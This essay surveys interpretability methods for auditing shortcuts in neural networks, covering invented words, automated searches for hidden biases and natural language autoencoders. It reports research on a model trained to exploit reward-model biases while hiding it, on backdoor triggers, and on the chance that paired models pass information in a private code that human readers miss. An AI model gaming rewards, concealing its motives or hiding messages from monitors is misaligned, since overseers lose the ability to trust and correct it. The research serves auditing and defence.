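An auditor can label the difference between two groups of images without being able to see what it is. Here, a difference counts as a named concept if a program can compute it for each image. The network contains such a program for every feature it uses, so all of them can be named in this sense. But a hospital can't tell from a label like "feature 17" whether the network is responding to a disease or to a scanner. A useful name lets someone who has never run the network recognise the feature in a new image or find out where it comes from. Researchers disagree about whether every feature can have such a name.

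### Invented words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They treat understanding a machine as a communication problem that requires new words. Some of these words would be used to teach machines human concepts, and others to name machine concepts that people have yet to learn.

They also show how to train such a word. A language model represents each word of its input as an embedding, a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word with its own embedding and leave the model's weights unchanged. They then adjust the embedding using preference data (records of which responses fit the concept better) so that a prompt containing the word produces the preferred kind of response.

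One word trained this way controls the length of a model's responses, and another makes the responses more varied. Both concepts already have ordinary names, so these examples show only that a new word can carry a human concept into a model. An audit needs words that carry a model's concepts to people. A third word comes closer, because it stands for the model's own concept of a good response. People can use it in prompts to see what such responses look like, but they still have to work out what the responses have in common, as an auditor must with a ranking of training images.

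Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can master, with help, what is just beyond their current ability. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's chess concepts were good candidates because they already knew more about chess than almost anyone. Other concepts may be too difficult for anyone to learn. Hewitt and colleagues argue that adversarial examples will probably continue to exist and that people will not be able to reason about them, in reply to those who expect larger models to converge on human concepts.

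An invented word could still be useful for a pattern that nobody can see. Suppose a computer search finds a faint pattern that changes a network's diagnoses. An auditor could call it "pattern A", add it to 1,000 x-rays and count how many diagnoses change. That would measure how much the network relies on the pattern in those images, but it wouldn't show whether the pattern normally comes from diseased tissue or from the x-ray machine. The unfamiliar name also discourages people from assuming that the pattern is a familiar feature such as cloudiness.

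### Concepts proposed by a language model

Language models can also add ordinary phrases to a vocabulary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe a program that searches for biases a model doesn't cite in its written reasoning. By "bias" they mean any systematic effect of an attribute on the model's decisions, whether or not it is unfair. They tested seven models on three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. The program works as follows:

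1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and shows three from each group to a second language model, which proposes attributes that might affect the decisions.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes it. A language model screens out attributes whose edits also change something else.
3. It gives both versions to the model under test and records the pairs in which the decision differs.
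4. It reports the attribute if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other, and if the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of those pairs.

If *b* decisions change in favour of the attribute and *c* change against it, the test in the last step depends on (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). The program requires stronger evidence when it tests more attributes, to limit false alarms.

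In a test on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often (*p* = 0.0000009). It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The 3.7-point difference is a net gain of about 92 approvals, and the *p*-value corresponds to a test statistic of about 4.9. Together, these figures imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. A single pair of applications with different outcomes is therefore weak evidence of bias, because many decisions change in the opposite direction.

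In the hiring task, the program found that several models favoured women and applicants with names common among Black Americans. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the rate of interview offers. Some entries are ranges because the program tested the same bias in several ways, such as changing a first name or a pronoun.

| Model | Women | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
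| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

A model listed as "None reported" may still have been biased. In most such cases, the model cited the attribute too often for the bias to count as hidden.

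Earlier researchers had found biases about gender and race by hand. The program also found some they had not looked for, including effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. QwQ-32B offered interviews 4.0 points more often to applicants with better Spanish. Whether that is a shortcut depends on the job. Across all three tasks, a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a strict test, unless the intervals were calculated without accounting for the pairing of the applications.

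The program can find only attributes that the proposing model can put into words, because the program needs a description of each attribute, instructions for adding and removing it, and a guide for recognising it in the written reasoning. The proposing model is also given only 30 applications and none of the tested model's decisions, so it can't identify patterns in the errors. If one application in 100 contained a telltale formatting mark, a random sample of 30 would include the mark only 26% of the time.

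Capture-recapture, a method epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases a search has missed, could be used to estimate how many attributes language models have missed. Suppose one model proposes 40 attributes that pass the test, a second proposes 30, and 24 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30/24 = 50, of which the models have found 46. But this total excludes any feature that neither model can phrase, because the method counts only attributes that the models had some chance of proposing.

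### Descriptions written from the internal state

Natural language autoencoders start from the model's internal state, so nobody has to propose a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model they want to examine. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations *h* from one layer at one point in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 word fragments. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild *h*. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activations *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

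1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor therefore fails to recover 20% to 40% of the variance from the text. Like the error of a sparse autoencoder, this remainder could be unimportant or contain a shortcut.

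The method helped explain a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's only obvious hint, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

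This was a shortcut in the sense used here, because subtle traces of translation predicted the language of the "right" response. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, which was enough for the researchers to find the faulty data that caused the behavior. They did not show which details of the English wording the model was responding to.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the natural language autoencoder on a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included fake documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured recipes that include chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting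 such biases. Auditors with the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped auditors connect the biases they had found to a common cause. It did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

The demonstration is impressive, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights contained knowledge of the fake documents. It might have produced phrases about reward models partly from that knowledge instead of reading them from the activations. A useful negative control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from a version of the model that never saw the documents and count how often it still mentions reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's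 internal state, after judging that the earlier rules gave too little. They finalized the rules before grading all the runs, but the change favoured tools of this kind.

### False claims and hidden codes

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and true statements are more likely to recur at neighbouring points in the text. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. These checks cover only statements about the text, because nobody can directly check a statement that the model suspects something.

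A description could also carry information beyond its plain meaning. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the two copies would do equally well with a private code. In some early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose. The same problem exists in concept bottleneck models, where the score for one concept can contain information about another, and in subliminal learning, where lists of numbers carry a trait that no reader can see.

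Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against one that depends on which examples the verbalizer includes. If naming one Korean king instead of another gave the reconstructor information unrelated to either king, that information would survive paraphrasing and translation.

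Other results suggest that a mild version of this may happen. Removing a false statement related to the text's theme damaged the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictions also lowered the score substantially. A false statement about a king may only indicate to the reconstructor that the subject is Korean history, which would be harmless. Researchers could test whether it conveys more by replacing each false detail with a different one on the same theme. If the score barely changed, only the theme would matter, but a large drop would mean that the specific detail carried information a human reader would miss.

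Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when a secret trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

Researchers can study the boundary with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and here it records how small changes at an intermediate layer affect the model's later activations. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text into one linear map per layer, which researchers use to list the concepts the layer represents as words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). The average can be very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version groups similar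 activations, computes a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

An auditor could use such a map to split an internal state into a part that points towards particular words and a part that doesn't. If deleting the second part changed the model's answers, the model would be relying on something the lens can't express. But the lens can also miss a feature because it averages over contexts. If a pattern makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, although it matters in every context. Another method may therefore still be able to put into words information that the lens misses.

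### The case that most neurons are describable

Sparse autoencoders and their successors became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to describe. A neuron in one image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this explanation was largely mistaken.

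Cammarata improved the design of an old image network, InceptionV1, and retrained it at the same size on the same data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but still did not mix unrelated things. In language models, how a neuron developed often explains why it seems to mix unrelated things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

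A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata examined each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata cautions that the Qwen3-32B percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor considers.

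Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supply more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network that the model selects for each word raised its loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A language model that read only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion word fragments.

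A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still contribute the same thing to the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives the example of a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Using the J-lens to interpret what neurons contribute, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers trained into models, including through subliminal learning.

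These results are good evidence that far more of a language model can be described than most researchers believed in 2023. If the neurons have names and only a few of them matter at a time, an auditor might describe any shortcut by listing the neurons involved. The evidence is weaker for the rare or faint features that auditors most need to find.

The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. The description "Colorado" could pass it even if the neuron also responded to an unusual punctuation mark common in texts about Colorado. A harder test would use texts about Colorado that lack the mark and texts about other subjects that contain it. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so it can hide a rare shortcut, just as the average error of a sparse autoencoder can. Shortcuts could also be hidden in the 2% to 4% of poles that nobody yet understands, which would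 number 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with a million neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needs about 20 times as many neurons. A complete explanation of one word could therefore become longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

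The choice of text also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text may not predict what a neuron does on an input unlike any the researchers tested. In a reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers wanted to understand networks partly to predict their behavior in unfamiliar situations.

The most serious difficulty is that labeling each part doesn't necessarily describe the pattern the parts form. Position and brightness fully describe each pixel in an x-ray, but nobody can fully describe the combination of pixels that reveals a patient's race. A shortcut could likewise consist of small contributions from hundreds of clearly labeled neurons. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system, but the map alone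 has not been enough to explain how the system works.

A label can also describe what a neuron represents without describing what activates it. A neuron labeled "dog" may fit that label on every ordinary photograph and still respond to an imperceptible pattern that marks dogs in the training data. The label would be accurate, but the shortcut would remain unnamed, as the traces of translation did in Claude.

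### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was giving less priority to fully explaining neural networks and more to safety work likely to produce results within about 18 months. The team says it has been difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

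The need for these tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's change of approach also reflects the need to investigate real incidents of misbehavior, so it is only weak evidence that a complete account is impossible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Neither decision refutes Goodfire, since most neurons could be describable even if a complete account of how they work together remained out of reach. But Anthropic's assessment means that an auditor shouldn't treat a readable description as proof of what a model is using.

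### A test that could decide the matter

A fair test would need a shortcut that has no name, even though each of its parts does. Researchers could choose 500 common words at random and assign each a small positive or negative weight. They could then build a training set of reviews in which the total weight of a review's words usually predicts whether the review is favourable. They could compute this shortcut exactly for any text, but nobody could describe it in a short phrase.

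After confirming that a model relied on the shortcut, the experimenters would give it to a team that didn't know the rule. That team could use neuron descriptions, natural language autoencoders or any other tool, and would write down what the model responds to. A separate group, with no access to the model, would use that account to predict the model's answers on new reviews. In half of these reviews, the shortcut would point to the wrong answer, so predictions based on an account that mentioned only the reviews' meaning would be wrong.

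The tools would also need a negative control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many explanation methods produce plausible accounts even of networks with random weights, and argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. The first team would therefore examine two copies of the model, one trained on reviews with the shortcut and one on reviews without it, and would not know which was which. An account that described the same hidden pattern in both copies would be a false alarm.

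If the predictions were accurate for the model with the shortcut, Goodfire's view would have passed a demanding test, because labels for the parts would have been enough to recover the pattern. If most neurons had convincing descriptions but the predictions failed on the reversed reviews, describable neurons would not be enough for an audit. The account might also work only as a list of 500 weights that a computer has to add up. That would name the shortcut only in the sense that a program could compute it, and a person reading a review still couldn't tell whether it was there.

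Researchers could run a similar test on images without planting a shortcut. They could describe the neurons of a network that recognises race from chest x-rays, then ask people or programs that have only the descriptions to reproduce the network's scores on new images. Counts of grey levels already predict race with an AUC of 0.77, so predictions made from the descriptions would need an AUC well above that, and close to the network's 0.97, to show that the descriptions name the signal.
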